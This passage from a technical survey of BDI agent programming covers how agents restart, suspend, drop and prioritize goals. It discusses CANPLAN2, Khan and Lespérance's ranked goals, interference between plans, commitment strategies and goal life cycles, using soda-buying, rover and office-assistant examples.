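Whether it does so depends on the function. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues require only that it return some non-empty plan for the goal and the agent's current beliefs. The old plan is already gone when the agent calls the function, so the function may return the same plan again unless the agent's beliefs record the failure. The agent could then endlessly discard and regenerate its plan for taking soda. In CANPLAN2, the reserve prevents this within a single attempt, because it no longer contains the plan that got stuck.

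Discarding a plan at once can be a mistake if the obstacle is temporary. CANPLAN2's fallback rule keeps a stuck plan until an alternative can run, but its restart rule discards the plan at once. Suppose the plan for getting soda is to go to the shop, pay and take a can, but another customer is blocking the fridge after the agent pays. The strategy has no next step and differs from Δ, so the goal restarts and the agent loses its place in the plan. If the plan is still applicable, the agent selects it again and pays a second time. Sardina and Padgham write that a goal should restart only if this offers another way of reaching it, but their rule doesn't check that. A Jason programmer could handle this case with a plan for −!getSoda that asks for the money back before trying again.

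### Plans that run but never work

The agent in the soda example ended up buying water because the plan for getSoda had the context condition SodaInShop. Suppose the programmer had written ShopOpen instead. The agent finds the shelf empty and can't take a soda, so the goal restarts. The shop is still open, so the agent selects the same plan, gets stuck at the shelf, and the goal restarts again. Selecting and restarting both count as steps, so the goal is never blocked, and the CANPLAN2 agent keeps trying to get soda and never buys water, just like the CAN agent.

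In other cases every action works and the plan still fails. Imagine a vending machine that takes coins and delivers nothing, and an agent with this rule:

getSoda : HasCoin ← insertCoin ; pressButton

The agent inserts a coin and presses the button. Its sensors detect no can, so HasSoda is false when the plan ends, and the goal restarts. With 20 coins, the agent does this 20 times. The plan stops being applicable only when the coins run out, which blocks the goal and lets the agent fall back on water. If the machine needed no coins, the agent would press the button forever. The goal would never be achieved or blocked, and the agent would never believe it impossible.

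Sardina and Padgham's mechanism assumes that whenever a plan's context condition holds, there is sufficient reason to believe that the agent will achieve the goal. They acknowledge that without this assumption, the restart rule can make an agent overcommit to a goal for which it always has plans it can run, but none that work. The assumption is demanding. A programmer can easily write down when it is possible to press a button, but would have to know which machines are broken to write down when pressing it will produce a can.

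A CANPLAN2 programmer can already make an agent stop after a fixed number of attempts, by having the plan count attempts in the belief base and using "three attempts made", for example, as the failure condition. Winikoff and colleagues designed the failure condition to let programmers give agents different degrees of commitment. The plan has to update the count before any action that might get stuck, or some attempts will go uncounted.

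A good limit is hard to choose, though. If a machine delivers a can on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, an agent with a limit of three gives up without a can 73 per cent of the time. Raising the limit to 20 reduces this to 12 per cent, but costs the agent 20 coins whenever the machine is completely broken. Other parts of the program can also no longer treat the failure condition as evidence that the goal is out of reach.

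**Lookahead planning.** The programmer can put the soda goal inside a planning goal, Plan(Goal(HasSoda, !getSoda, D)). Before each step, the interpreter looks for a complete run that ends with HasSoda. This solves the problem with ShopOpen. Once the agent sees the empty shelf, no run ends with HasSoda, because takeSoda requires SodaInShop. The planning goal becomes ?false, and the agent falls back on water.

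The broken machine is harder to detect because the planner relies on the programmer's description of each action. If pressButton is described as delivering a can, the planner approves the plan, and the agent loses a coin. It doesn't lose a second one, because CANPLAN2 switches off fallbacks and restarts inside a planning goal. After the first coin, no complete run remains, so the planning goal fails. But the agent also gives up after one coin on a machine that would have worked on the second try. Sardina and Padgham list the lack of any repair for failed planning goals among the language's limitations.

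Searching ahead also takes time. With ten subgoals and three plans for each, there are 3¹⁰ (59,049) combinations of plans, and in the worst case the interpreter has to try all of them.

An agent could also learn how likely each plan is to succeed by recording how often it has worked. One estimate of a plan's chance of success is (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2), which gives an untried plan 50 per cent. After eight failures and no successes, the estimate is 10 per cent. If the plan's context condition requires a higher estimate than that, the plan is no longer applicable, so the soda goal becomes blocked and the agent turns to water. Adding this requirement brings the context condition closer to what Sardina and Padgham assume it is, which is a reason to expect the plan to succeed.

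The agent loses eight coins learning this, and what it learns may not apply to other vending machines. If it keeps one record for all machines, a single broken one can lead it to avoid the rest, but if it keeps a separate record for each, it has to lose eight coins in every broken one. Its records can also go out of date. Once the estimate has fallen to 10 per cent, the agent stops using the machine, so it won't find out if the owner repairs it. To find out, it would have to risk a coin now and then on a plan that it expects to fail.

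## When does one goal block another?

Suppose the thirsty agent has one coin left, enough for either a soda or the bus home. Each goal is achievable alone, but no path leads to both. In that sense the goals block each other, although the agent could still take the next step towards either. GOAL lets an agent store goals that cannot be true together, and van Riemsdijk's default rules sort conflicting goals into compatible sets, but neither determines which goal the agent should pursue.

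### Goals in order of priority

Khan and Lespérance use a ranking to determine when one goal blocks another. An agent stores its goals at numbered levels, with the most important at level 0. Each level holds one goal, which may combine several conditions. Stored goals may conflict, and some may be impossible. The logic derives the agent's chosen goals from the stored goals. These chosen goals correspond to intentions and must be achievable together.

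The derivation treats each goal as a set of paths. Let Gₙ be the set of paths on which the goal at level n comes true. Let R be the set of paths that start from a situation the agent thinks it could be in. The agent knows that all other paths are impossible, so it ignores them. It then goes through the levels in order and narrows down a set of chosen paths, C:

```
C₀ = G₀ ∩ R        if this contains any paths; otherwise C₀ = R
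Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∩ Gₙ     if this contains any paths; otherwise Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁
```

At each level, the agent checks whether any of the paths it has kept so far satisfy the next goal. If some do, the goal is active and the agent keeps only those paths. If none do, the goal is inactive and the agent keeps all the paths it had. A goal may be inactive because it is known to be impossible, or because it conflicts with one active goal ranked above it or with several of them together. For example, an agent with two coins can afford any two of a soda, a bus ticket and a newspaper, so whichever it ranks third is inactive.

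Khan and Lespérance's own example is an agent with three goals:

- level 0: □rich, always being rich;
- level 1: ◇PhD, getting a PhD at some time;
- level 2: □happy, always being happy.

The agent knows that it can't combine a PhD with always being rich, or with always being happy. It can be both rich and happy. This leaves five types of path:

| Type of path | Always rich? | PhD? | Always happy? |
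|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes |
| b | yes | no | no |
| c | no | yes | no |
| d | no | no | yes |
| e | no | no | no |

At level 0, the agent keeps types a and b. Neither includes a PhD, so the goal at level 1 is inactive and both types remain. At level 2, the agent keeps only type a, the paths on which it is always happy. It has therefore chosen to be always rich and always happy.

Then the agent goes bankrupt. Khan and Lespérance assume that this makes it impossible to be always rich but leaves each of the other goals possible. Types a and b drop out, and the agent goes through the levels again:

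| Level | Before the bankruptcy | After the bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| start | a, b, c, d, e | c, d, e |
| 0: always rich | a, b (active) | c, d, e (inactive) |
| 1: PhD | a, b (inactive) | c (active) |
| 2: always happy | a (active) | c (inactive) |

The agent now intends to get a PhD and no longer intends to be happy. It still has the goal of being happy, which remains possible on paths of type d. Being happy is compatible with being rich but not with getting a PhD, and the goal of being rich kept the PhD goal inactive for as long as the agent could be rich.

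A condition counts as a chosen goal if it holds on every path that belongs to all the sets C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on (Khan 2018, *Rational Agents*). The version printed in 2010 instead requires the condition to hold on every path in every one of these sets. Taken literally, that would exclude being happy as a chosen goal even before the bankruptcy, because C₀ includes paths of type b.

### Why the agent keeps inactive goals

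If an agent deleted its PhD goal on finding that a PhD would rule out being rich, it would have no reason to enrol after going bankrupt, even though a PhD would then be compatible with everything else it could still achieve. If it had never had the goal of being happy, it would have no goals left. Khan and Lespérance therefore remove a goal from the list only if the agent explicitly drops it.

Khan and Lespérance compare their account with one by Shapiro and Brewka, in which agents drop goals they believe are achieved or impossible. In Shapiro and Brewka's account, several goals may have equal priority, and the logic may resolve a conflict between them differently after each action. An agent that ranks the soda and the bus equally might switch from one to the other after an action that affected neither. Khan and Lespérance avoid this by requiring a complete ranking, so the designer has to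 settle every tie in advance.

Keeping a goal is not always useful. In this logic an agent's knowledge is always true, so after the bankruptcy □rich stays on the list but can never become active again. The goal would be worth keeping if the agent only believed it was bankrupt and the bank later found a mistake, but Khan and Lespérance leave mistaken beliefs to future work.

They prove several results about how goals change:

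- If an agent adopts a goal at level n, it becomes a chosen goal provided that it is compatible with the chosen goals above that level. Conflicts with lower goals don't matter. An agent that adopts the goal of running a marathon, and expects the training to make it miserable, will therefore run if it ranks the marathon above being happy.
- If an agent drops a goal, it no longer has that goal at the level where it was stored, unless the goal is inevitable. The same condition may still be a chosen goal if it follows from the agent's other chosen goals.
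- A chosen goal of the form ◇φ survives an action if the agent knows that φ is not yet true and ◇φ is still compatible with the chosen goals above it. The theorem excludes actions by which the agent drops any goal or adopts one at the same level or higher.
- An agent's chosen goals are consistent.

The proof of consistency is sound for a finite number of goals, but Khan allows infinitely many. Suppose an agent has the goal of pressing a button at some time and, at each level n below that, the goal of not pressing it during the first n steps. At every level, some path satisfies all the goals down to that point, so every goal is active. But no path satisfies the whole list, because pressing the button at any time violates a goal further down. Every condition therefore counts as a chosen goal, including a contradiction.

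### Priority and utility

Khan and Lespérance claim that their agent maximises its utility, a number expressing how good an outcome is for the agent. We can test this by giving each goal a value. Suppose a PhD is worth 5 to the agent, always being rich is worth 4 and always being happy is worth 3, and the agent ranks them in that order. The PhD is then at level 0 and makes both other goals inactive. The agent gets a utility of 5, although being rich and happy would have given it 7.

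The claim is true if each goal is worth more than all lower goals put together, as with values of 4, 2 and 1. Going through the levels in order then gives the best total, because no combination of lower goals can make up for losing a higher one. Few people's preferences are like this. Someone who would choose a PhD over either a garden or a dog may still prefer the garden and the dog together to the PhD. In the later thesis, Khan describes the agent more modestly as one that optimises its chosen goals.

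A designer can represent other preferences by ranking combinations of goals. One of Khan's examples is a traveller who prefers the Maldives to Key West and would rather not pay for a five-star hotel, but will pay for one to go to the Maldives. Each combination of place and hotel is a single goal at its own level. The designer could also rank "always rich and always happy" above the PhD. The list can be long, since ten separate goals form 1,023 combinations.

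The ranking also doesn't account for probability, because a goal is active if even one suitable path remains. A rich agent that has bet its whole fortune on one horse will keep the PhD goal inactive until the race is over, however unlikely the horse is to win.

### Plans that defeat each other

The agent in this example could not have had both wealth and a PhD, whatever plans it used. In other cases the goals are compatible, but the agent pursues them in ways that are not. Khan and Lespérance, in *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language (Extended Version)*, describe an agent with four blocks on a table: one blue, one yellow, one green and one red. It can pick up a block from the table and put it on another if both have nothing on top of them. It can't take a tower apart again. The agent has two goals:

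- to build a tower with the green block on a block that isn't yellow;
- to build a tower with the blue block on a block that isn't red.

In both towers, the lower block has to stand on the table. The green block can go on the blue or the red one, and the blue block can go on the green or the yellow one. Each of these four plans works alone, but only one pair achieves both goals:

| | Blue on green | Blue on yellow |
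|---|---|---|
| Green on blue | fails | fails |
| Green on red | fails | works |

A typical BDI agent chooses a plan for each goal separately. It may adopt the plans "blue on green" and "green on blue", carry out the first, and then be unable to move the green block, which makes the green tower impossible. The lookahead planning in CANPLAN2 doesn't prevent this because, as Khan and Lespérance point out, it examines each plan without regard to the agent's other plans.

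A programmer could add conditions to the plan rules to exclude clashes, but would have to foresee every combination of goals. In Khan and Lespérance's SR-APL (Simple Rational Agent Programming Language), the interpreter checks for clashes instead. The agent stores its plans in the same ranked list as its goals. It adopts a new plan only if, as far as it knows, there is a path on which it achieves all its chosen goals and completes all its plans, including the new one.

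In the example, this check rules out "blue on green" before the agent has looked for a way to build the green tower. If the agent puts blue on green straight away, it can't move the green block afterwards. It could put green on red first and then blue on green, but the green block would no longer be on the table, so this would not count as a blue tower. "Blue on yellow" passes the check, and after that only "green on red" does. Khan and Lespérance prove that if no outside events interfere, the agent always achieves both goals and then stops.

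When the agent adopts a plan, it adds to its list the goal of doing at least that plan. If the goal were to do the plan and nothing else, the agent could never work on two plans in turn. But "at least" also lets the agent procrastinate by doing unrelated actions. SR-APL therefore keeps a separate list of the plans the agent is pursuing, and the agent takes its actions from that list.

The path that passes the check may include actions that are in none of the plans. Suppose one plan has the single action a and another the single action b, and doing b makes a impossible until the agent does r. The agent may do b first, because it could continue with r and then a. But r is in neither plan, so the agent is stuck after b. It then uses a repair rule to search for a sequence of actions, in this case just r, that lets it continue.

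SR-APL uses a stricter version of the theory of priorities, in which the agent deletes a goal as soon as it becomes inactive and can't adopt a goal that conflicts with its chosen ones. Khan and Lespérance argue that an agent that keeps switching between goals wastes effort on revising its plans and is hard for a programmer to predict. Under the stricter version, the agent in the earlier example could not have stored the PhD goal alongside the goal of being rich. After the bankruptcy, it would drop the goal of being rich and keep the goal of being happy. The stricter version is closer to Bratman's account of intentions, but its agents miss opportunities that agents under the original version would take.

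Khan and Lespérance present SR-APL as a model of an ideal language and set aside how long its checks would take. They suggest that practical languages could use restricted versions of it.

### Inconsistent conditions and interfering plans

Two goal conditions are inconsistent if no path that is still open satisfies both. Two plans interfere if carrying out one prevents or spoils the other, though there may be another way to achieve both goals. An agent with inconsistent goals has to give one up, at least for now. If only its plans interfere, it can try a different order or a different plan.

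One plan can interfere with another by undoing an effect that the other still needs. For example, a Mars rover may drive to a rock to take a sample, then drive away for another experiment before taking it. Plans may also compete for resources. Winikoff's *An Integrated Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* distinguishes reusable resources, such as a communication channel, from consumable ones, such as fuel. Two plans can take turns using a channel, but if together they need more fuel than the rover has, it can't complete both in any order. If the rover also has no alternative plan that uses less fuel and no way to refuel, the goals themselves are incompatible.

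Whether two goals are inconsistent can depend on their timing, as with the film-goer who also wants to be at home. If a cat wants to eat food on a table and food on a shelf at the same time, Winikoff and colleagues say that it should choose the more important goal.

### Summaries of effects

Most agent platforms have no way to detect interference. Checking every way of combining an agent's plans would take too long, so Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003), in *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*, work with summaries. Starting from the simplest plans in its library and moving up to those with subgoals, the agent works out which effects each goal will or may have:

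- An effect is necessary for a goal if every plan for that goal has it.
- An effect is possible for a goal if at least one of those plans may have it.

Suppose a rover can send a picture either by satellite or by driving up a hill and using its radio. Both plans require it to raise its antenna, so raising the antenna is a necessary effect, while moving is only a possible effect. If another goal requires the rover to stay where it is, it can still send the picture by satellite. But both plans conflict with a goal that requires the antenna to be down, so the rover has to pursue those goals one after the other.

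*Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem* (Shaw, Farwer and Bordini, 2008) notes that Thangarajah and others had reported experiments on the individual types of reasoning. Shaw and Bordini had also proposed an alternative that needs no summaries. It translates the goals and plans into a Petri net, a model in which tokens move from place to place as events occur.

Winikoff cites later experiments with JACK, a commercial agent platform. The experimenters compared the standard platform with a version that could also detect conflicts over resources, stop steps of one plan from undoing those of another, and find steps that would help with several goals at once. They designed some tests to stress the new checks and others to resemble real applications. The checks gave a statistically significant benefit even when there were few interactions to reason about, and they added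 little overhead even when there were many.

### Goals that respond to interference

Winikoff's framework combines these checks in what he calls interaction-aware goals. Each plan lists the resources it needs and the conditions that must hold when it starts or while it runs. The agent calculates a lower and an upper estimate of the resources each goal needs. If a goal has several plans, the lower estimate is the amount needed by the plan that uses the least. For a consumable resource, the upper estimate is the total for all the plans, because the agent may have to try one after another. For example, if two routes to a site take 20 and 35 units of fuel, the estimates are 20 and 55.

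An interaction-aware goal responds to two kinds of trouble:

- If the agent doesn't have enough resources for all its active goals, and suspending this goal would help to solve the problem, the agent suspends it. It resumes the goal when there are enough resources.
- If the next action for this goal would violate a condition that another active goal needs to keep true, the agent suspends this goal until the danger has passed.

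A designer can also have the agent respond to a shortage by getting more of the resource, for instance by refuelling.

Winikoff illustrates this with a rover that has to do two experiments at site A and one at site B. Once it has driven to A for the first experiment, it must stay there until it has taken a sample. Driving to B would violate this condition, so the rover suspends the experiment at B. A further rule gives priority to goals that the rover can pursue where it is, so the rover does both experiments at A before it leaves and avoids a second trip there.

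The check for resources uses the upper estimates, so it can be overcautious. Suppose the rover has 60 units of fuel, one goal with an upper estimate of 55 and another that needs 20. The total of 75 exceeds the supply, so the rover suspends one of the goals, although both will need only 40 units if the route that uses less fuel works. The rule doesn't determine which goal to suspend, since suspending either would solve the problem. A ranking like Khan and Lespérance's could decide between them. Winikoff had not yet implemented the framework, and left tests of its benefits and computational overhead to future work.

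Suspending goals can change the order in which an agent acts, but this isn't enough if the agent has chosen the wrong plans. Suppose the agent with the coloured blocks has adopted the plans "blue on green" and "green on blue". Winikoff also defines a check for actions that would make another plan's precondition false, which detects that these two plans interfere. The agent might then suspend the goal of building the blue tower and put the green block on the blue one. When it resumes the suspended goal, the blue block is at the bottom of a tower that the agent can't take apart.

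## What should an agent do when a goal is achieved, impossible or blocked?

A commitment strategy is a rule that determines when an agent may stop pursuing a goal. An agent needs such a rule because it will achieve little if it gives up at every setback, and may wait forever if it never gives up. Nearly every strategy lets the agent stop once it believes it has achieved the goal or can't achieve it. Strategies differ on whether the agent may also drop a goal that it merely doubts it can achieve, or one that it could still achieve but no longer has a reason to.

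### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque build their account on achievement goals. In the slightly simplified form that Meyer and colleagues use, an agent has the achievement goal φ if it wants φ to become true and believes φ is false now. A persistent goal is an achievement goal that lasts:

```
AGOAL(φ)  =  GOAL(◇φ) ∧ BEL(¬φ)
PGOAL(φ)  =  AGOAL(φ) ∧ [ AGOAL(φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ BEL(□¬φ)) ]
```

The agent keeps the goal until it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true, and it must then drop the goal. If it believes φ, it can't also believe ¬φ, so the second half of AGOAL(φ) is false. If it believes φ will never be true, Cohen and Levesque's realism constraint prevents it from having ◇φ as a goal.

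The definition describes a commitment but doesn't enforce it. An agent that wants soda today and loses interest tomorrow for no reason hasn't broken a rule, because soda was never a persistent goal.

Meyer and colleagues report an objection by Herzig and Longin, who point out that an agent can abandon a goal as achieved only if it finds out that it has achieved it. Suppose an agent sends a message, believes it hasn't arrived yet, and believes it will never learn whether it did. The agent can still have the message's arrival as an achievement goal, although it expects never to be able to drop the goal as achieved. Herzig and Longin therefore replace the definition of an achievement goal with GOAL(◇BEL(φ)) ∧ ¬BEL(φ), so that the agent aims to believe φ and keeps the goal for as long as it doesn't. An agent that becomes unsure whether φ is true can then keep its achievement goal, whereas under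 the original definition it loses the goal as soon as it stops believing ¬φ. However, the new definition rules out goals whose outcome the agent will never learn, such as those people have when they plant an oak for their great-grandchildren.

### Fanatics and reasons

A student comes home late without a key and decides to climb over the wall. Then another student arrives and opens the door. If climbing the wall is a persistent goal, the first student is a fanatic who must climb it anyway, because they haven't yet done so and still can.

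Cohen and Levesque's full definition avoids this with an escape clause, ψ:

```
AGOAL(φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ BEL(□¬φ) ∨ ψ)
```

The clause lets a modeller tie a goal to the reason for it, which may be a belief or another goal. In the example from Meyer and colleagues, ψ is that someone has opened the door. Cohen and Levesque also use such ties between agents. For instance, one person's commitment to carrying a sofa could depend on believing that the other person still means to carry it.

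The clause allows the student to stop but doesn't require it. Unlike the two beliefs, ψ doesn't contradict the goal, so a student who climbs the wall next to an open door still fits the definition. The definition also doesn't restrict what ψ can be. If ψ is something trivial, such as "it is Tuesday", the agent is hardly committed at all. Meyer and colleagues leave ψ out of their version because such a general condition makes it hard to prove anything beyond specific cases.

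The soda example shows a further limit of tying a goal to its reason. The agent can drop the goal when the reason disappears, but not when a better way of serving the same reason becomes available. The agent wants soda because it is thirsty. At the empty shelf it is still thirsty, so its reason still holds, and if a delivery is due on Thursday, it doesn't believe that soda is impossible. It therefore has to keep its soda goal unless the modeller has thought of including water in ψ.

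### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Rao and Georgeff define three commitment strategies for an agent that intends φ to come true on every path. Let I stand for INTEND(inevitable(◇φ)). In the notation of Meyer and colleagues, the strategies are:

```
blind:          I → inevitable( I U BEL(φ) )
single-minded:  I → inevitable( I U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional(◇φ))) )
open-minded:    I → inevitable( I U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional(◇φ))) )
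```

A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also stop when it no longer believes that success is possible, and an open-minded agent when it no longer has success as a goal. The table shows when each may give up the intention to have a soda. The last column is for an agent with a persistent goal and no escape clause.

| Situation | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded | Persistent goal |
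|---|---|---|---|---|
| It believes it has a soda | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| It believes soda has gone for good | no | yes | yes | yes |
| It has no idea whether there will ever be more soda | no | yes | yes | no |
| A delivery is due on Thursday, but a friend has given it lemonade and it no longer wants soda | no | no | yes | no |
| A delivery is due on Thursday, and it still wants soda | no | no | no | no |

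The third row shows that the agents need different beliefs to drop the goal as impossible. Cohen and Levesque's agent must believe that there will never be soda, while doubt is enough for a single-minded agent, which only has to stop believing that there could be.

Rao and Georgeff's other axioms connect the three strategies. What is true on every path is also true on some path, an agent has the options it intends as goals, and it believes in the options it has as goals. This gives the chain

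INTEND(inevitable(◇φ)) → INTEND(optional(◇φ)) → GOAL(optional(◇φ)) → BEL(optional(◇φ)).

The last step implies that whatever frees a single-minded agent also frees an open-minded one. The whole chain also implies that a blindly committed agent can't come to believe that soda is gone for good while it intends to have one. An agent with that intention must believe that having a soda is possible, and a blindly committed agent keeps the intention until it believes it has one.

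Rao and Georgeff also add an axiom that no intention lasts forever. Since a blindly committed agent can drop its intention only once it believes φ, it will inevitably come to believe φ, though the belief may be false. If there is no soda left anywhere, the agent can satisfy all the axioms only by wrongly believing that it has one. By the same argument, a single-minded agent will eventually either believe it has succeeded or stop believing that it can.

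The formulas also avoid the Little Nell problem, in which a rescuer intends to save Little Nell from mortal danger. Because the rescuer is confident in the plan, he believes that she will be safe and concludes that there is no need to save her. Under all three strategies, the rescuer may stop once he believes that she is already safe. Believing that she is safe on some future path isn't enough, because there may be other paths on which nobody rescues her.

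In KARO, agents commit to actions, and giving up a commitment is also an action, called uncommit. An agent can't uncommit from an action it knows will bring about one of its goals. If it no longer knows it can carry out the action, it can uncommit but doesn't have to. Meyer and colleagues point out that a computer can check this condition more easily than the other definitions, which refer to a possibly infinite future.

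### Commitment as a list of conditions

An interpreter can't look ahead along every path, but it can test conditions against the belief base. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues include these conditions in the goal, which they represent as g(C, E, S, π). S is the goal's state, either active or suspended, and π is its current plan. C and E are sets of pairs ⟨condition, action⟩, where the action is ACTIVATE, SUSPEND or DROP.

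- When the agent adopts a goal, the goal is suspended and its plan is empty.
- The interpreter tests the conditions in C while the plan is unfinished, and those in E when the plan is empty.
- If a condition follows from the belief base, the interpreter may take the paired action. It activates a suspended goal, suspends an active goal, or drops an active goal along with whatever remains of its plan.
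- An active goal gets a new plan, or takes a step of its current plan, only if none of its conditions for suspending or dropping holds.

An achievement goal with success condition s and failure condition f is

```
A(s, f) = g( {⟨s ∨ f, DROP⟩},  {⟨s ∨ f, DROP⟩, ⟨true, ACTIVATE⟩} )
```

The agent can activate this goal as soon as it adopts it, because "true" always holds. The goal then works much like CAN's Goal(s, P, f), except that when a plan ends without success, the agent asks for a new plan instead of restarting the old one.

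The reactive maintenance goal uses only the second set:

```
M(φ) = g( {},  {⟨φ, SUSPEND⟩, ⟨¬φ, ACTIVATE⟩} )
```

Because C is empty, the agent finishes each repair plan before it checks φ again. If a robot has the goal M(charged) and its sensor breaks during a repair, leaving the robot with no belief about whether it is charged, it keeps making plans to recharge.

These rules let an agent drop only active goals, which is awkward when a suspended maintenance goal should end. Suppose the robot should look after its battery until the museum closes down. If the museum closes while the goal is suspended, the robot has to activate the goal before dropping it. The designer adds ⟨closed, ACTIVATE⟩ and ⟨closed, DROP⟩ to both sets, and changes the condition for suspending to charged ∧ ¬closed.

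The conditions for dropping a goal determine how committed the agent is. With ⟨s, DROP⟩ alone, the agent is blindly committed. Adding the failure condition f makes it roughly single-minded, although, as in Cohen and Levesque's logic, it needs positive evidence of failure rather than just doubt. Open-minded commitment is harder to express because it depends on whether the agent still has some other goal, and the conditions test only the agent's beliefs.

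### What CANPLAN2 guarantees

Sardina and Padgham call a CANPLAN2 agent single-minded if, for each declarative goal it is pursuing, neither the success condition nor the failure condition follows from its beliefs. They prove in Theorem 1 that an agent that starts single-minded is single-minded after every execution cycle, whatever the environment does, because it ends each cycle by removing every goal whose success or failure condition it believes. The earlier languages CAN and CANPLAN lack this step, so their agents may go on pursuing a goal they have already achieved.

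The theorem has an exception that the proof sketch does not account for. Suppose the soda goal is inside a planning goal, and the agent learns on its way to the shop that soda has been discontinued. To remove the soda goal, the interpreter would have to take a step inside the planning goal, which it may do only if that step is part of a complete successful run. Such a run no longer exists, so the soda goal remains after the cycle ends. It disappears only when the agent next selects this intention and the whole planning goal fails.

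Even without this exception, Theorem 1 covers only half of what Rao and Georgeff mean by single-mindedness. It ensures that agents drop goals when they should, but not that they keep them otherwise. An agent that dropped all its goals at the first obstacle would count as single-minded under Sardina and Padgham's definition, since it would have no goals left to check.

Theorem 3 covers the other half by listing every reason for which a declarative goal can disappear during a cycle. At least one of these must be true:

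1. The agent believes the success condition.
2. The agent believes the failure condition.
3. The goal served a higher goal in the same chain, and one of the following happened:
   - (a) the agent came to believe the higher goal's success or failure condition;
   - (b) the goal had no next step, neither it nor any goal between it and the higher goal had an alternative plan to run, and the higher goal did have one;
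   - (c) the higher goal was a planning goal that could not continue.

If quenching its thirst is also a declarative goal, the agent drops the soda goal by 3(a) once it has drunk a glass of lemonade. At the empty shelf, it drops the soda goal by 3(b), because the shop has water. The escape clause and all three of Rao and Georgeff's strategies failed to handle this case. CANPLAN2 handles it because the program records which goal serves which and what other plans there are for the higher goal.

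Sardina and Padgham call this strategy "flexible single-minded" and place it between single-minded and open-minded commitment. It is flexible only about the means to a goal. A goal at the top of a chain serves no other goal, so the agent can drop it only by 1 or 2.

### A fuller life cycle

CANPLAN2 has no suspended goals, and in van Riemsdijk and colleagues' framework a goal that the agent hasn't started is in the same state as one it has set aside. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2014), in *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents*, distinguish five states:

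| State | What the agent does with the goal |
|---|---|
| Pending | It has adopted the goal but not started on it. |
| Monitoring | It watches the condition of a maintenance goal and runs no plan. |
| Active | It pursues the goal. |
| Suspended | It has set the goal aside, perhaps with a plan half done. |
| Aborting | It runs a clean-up plan and then drops the goal. |

An achievement goal moves from pending to active when the agent activates it. A maintenance goal instead moves from pending to monitoring, and becomes active when its condition is false or the agent predicts that it soon will be. The agent then adopts an achievement goal to restore or protect the condition. If that achievement goal succeeds, the maintenance goal returns to monitoring. If it fails, the agent drops the maintenance goal too, which seems unwise for a goal such as keeping the battery charged.

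The agent can suspend a goal that is pending, monitoring or active. It can drop a goal from any state except aborting, in which case the agent must finish cleaning up first. The agent completes all changes of goal state before it executes another step of any plan.

Each goal has its own identifier, and the agent records its decisions about goals as beliefs, so the conditions on one goal can refer to another. For example, a rule makes the agent drop a subgoal when it decides to drop the parent goal, and similar rules cover suspending and aborting. Goals can therefore be tied to the reasons for them, as Cohen and Levesque wanted. But dropping a subgoal doesn't by itself remove the parent goal.

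In Harland and colleagues' approach, an agent drops a blocked achievement goal if it can find no plan for it. They considered suspending the goal, since a plan might turn up later, but decided that this could leave the agent with a large number of suspended goals. A thirsty agent that finds neither soda nor water would therefore drop its goal of quenching its thirst, whereas a CANPLAN2 agent could wait for Thursday. To make the first agent wait, the programmer can write the delay into a plan, using a construct that holds up the next step until a condition is true.

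### A day on Mars

Harland and colleagues illustrate the life cycle with a rover modelled on NASA's Curiosity. At dawn the rover starts on its goal of carrying out some experiments, using a four-step plan, p1 to p4. Its goals of looking after the battery, investigating interesting rocks and returning to base by dusk have higher priority.

| Event | State of the experiment goal | Plan |
|---|---|---|
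| Dawn breaks | active | p1 ; p2 ; p3 ; p4 |
| During p3, the rover predicts that its battery will fall below 10 per cent | suspended | p3 ; p4 |
| The battery is full again | active | p3 ; p4 |
| During p4, the rover sees an interesting rock | suspended | p4 |
| It has analysed the rock, but it is nearly dusk | aborting | save the results so far |
| It has saved the results | dropped | none |

The experiment goal's failure condition is that it is dusk and the experiments are unfinished. If the rover had carried on until then, it would have dropped the goal immediately, without saving anything. The goal of returning starts shortly before dusk, so the rover can abort the experiments while there is still time to clean up.

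Such conditions are easy to get wrong, as the second resumption in the authors' extended version of the story shows. The rover stays where it is overnight with its experiments suspended, then resumes them at dawn. But a suspended goal is still subject to its failure condition, so as the goal is written, the rover should drop it at dusk. The designer would have to remove dusk from the failure condition to let the rover stay out overnight and resume the experiments.

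Resuming a goal is also more complicated than the table shows, because the formal rule for reactivating an achievement goal discards the old plan and requires a new one. In the example, the new plan happens to match the remaining steps of the old one, but a planner that returned all four steps would make the rover repeat p1 and p2. In van Riemsdijk and colleagues' framework, by contrast, the suspended goal keeps its plan, and the agent continues from where it stopped unless the plan has become stuck.

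To test the rules, Harland and colleagues wrote a prototype in about 750 lines of Prolog and used it to check the rover example. This shows that the rules can run together in at least one case. They did not compare the rover's performance with that of an agent using simpler rules, so the example doesn't show how much the extra states help.

### Cleaning up

The rover only had to save some data, but other unfinished plans leave obligations behind. *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2015) describes a software assistant that helps an office worker, Alice, submit a paper to a conference. The assistant has obtained a reference number for the paper and asked Alice's manager for permission to publish. If Alice cancels the submission and the assistant simply drops the goal, the manager keeps considering a pointless request and the number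 stays reserved.

Harland and colleagues therefore distinguish dropping a goal, which just stops the work, from aborting it, which also runs a clean-up plan. The manager has already read the request, so the assistant can't undo it, but it can send a cancellation. Suspending a goal may also need a clean-up plan. In Alice's company, only papers in progress may have a request pending, so the assistant cancels the request when Alice puts the paper aside and sends a new one when she resumes.

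The order of these steps depends on the operation:

- To abort a goal, the agent works from the bottom up. It first aborts the subgoals, so the request to the manager is cancelled before the plan that led to it cleans up after itself.
- To suspend a goal, the agent works from the top down, because suspending the higher goal may lead it to abort some of the subgoals.

Aborting a plan is also different from aborting its goal. If the assistant aborts one plan for getting permission, it may try another, but if it aborts the goal itself, it tries no more plans.

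The earlier *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008) dealt with suspension but did not allow for aborting a suspended task. Combining the two operations raises new questions. For example, if Alice cancels her paper while it is suspended, the assistant's clean-up plan needs to take into account that it has already withdrawn the request to her manager.

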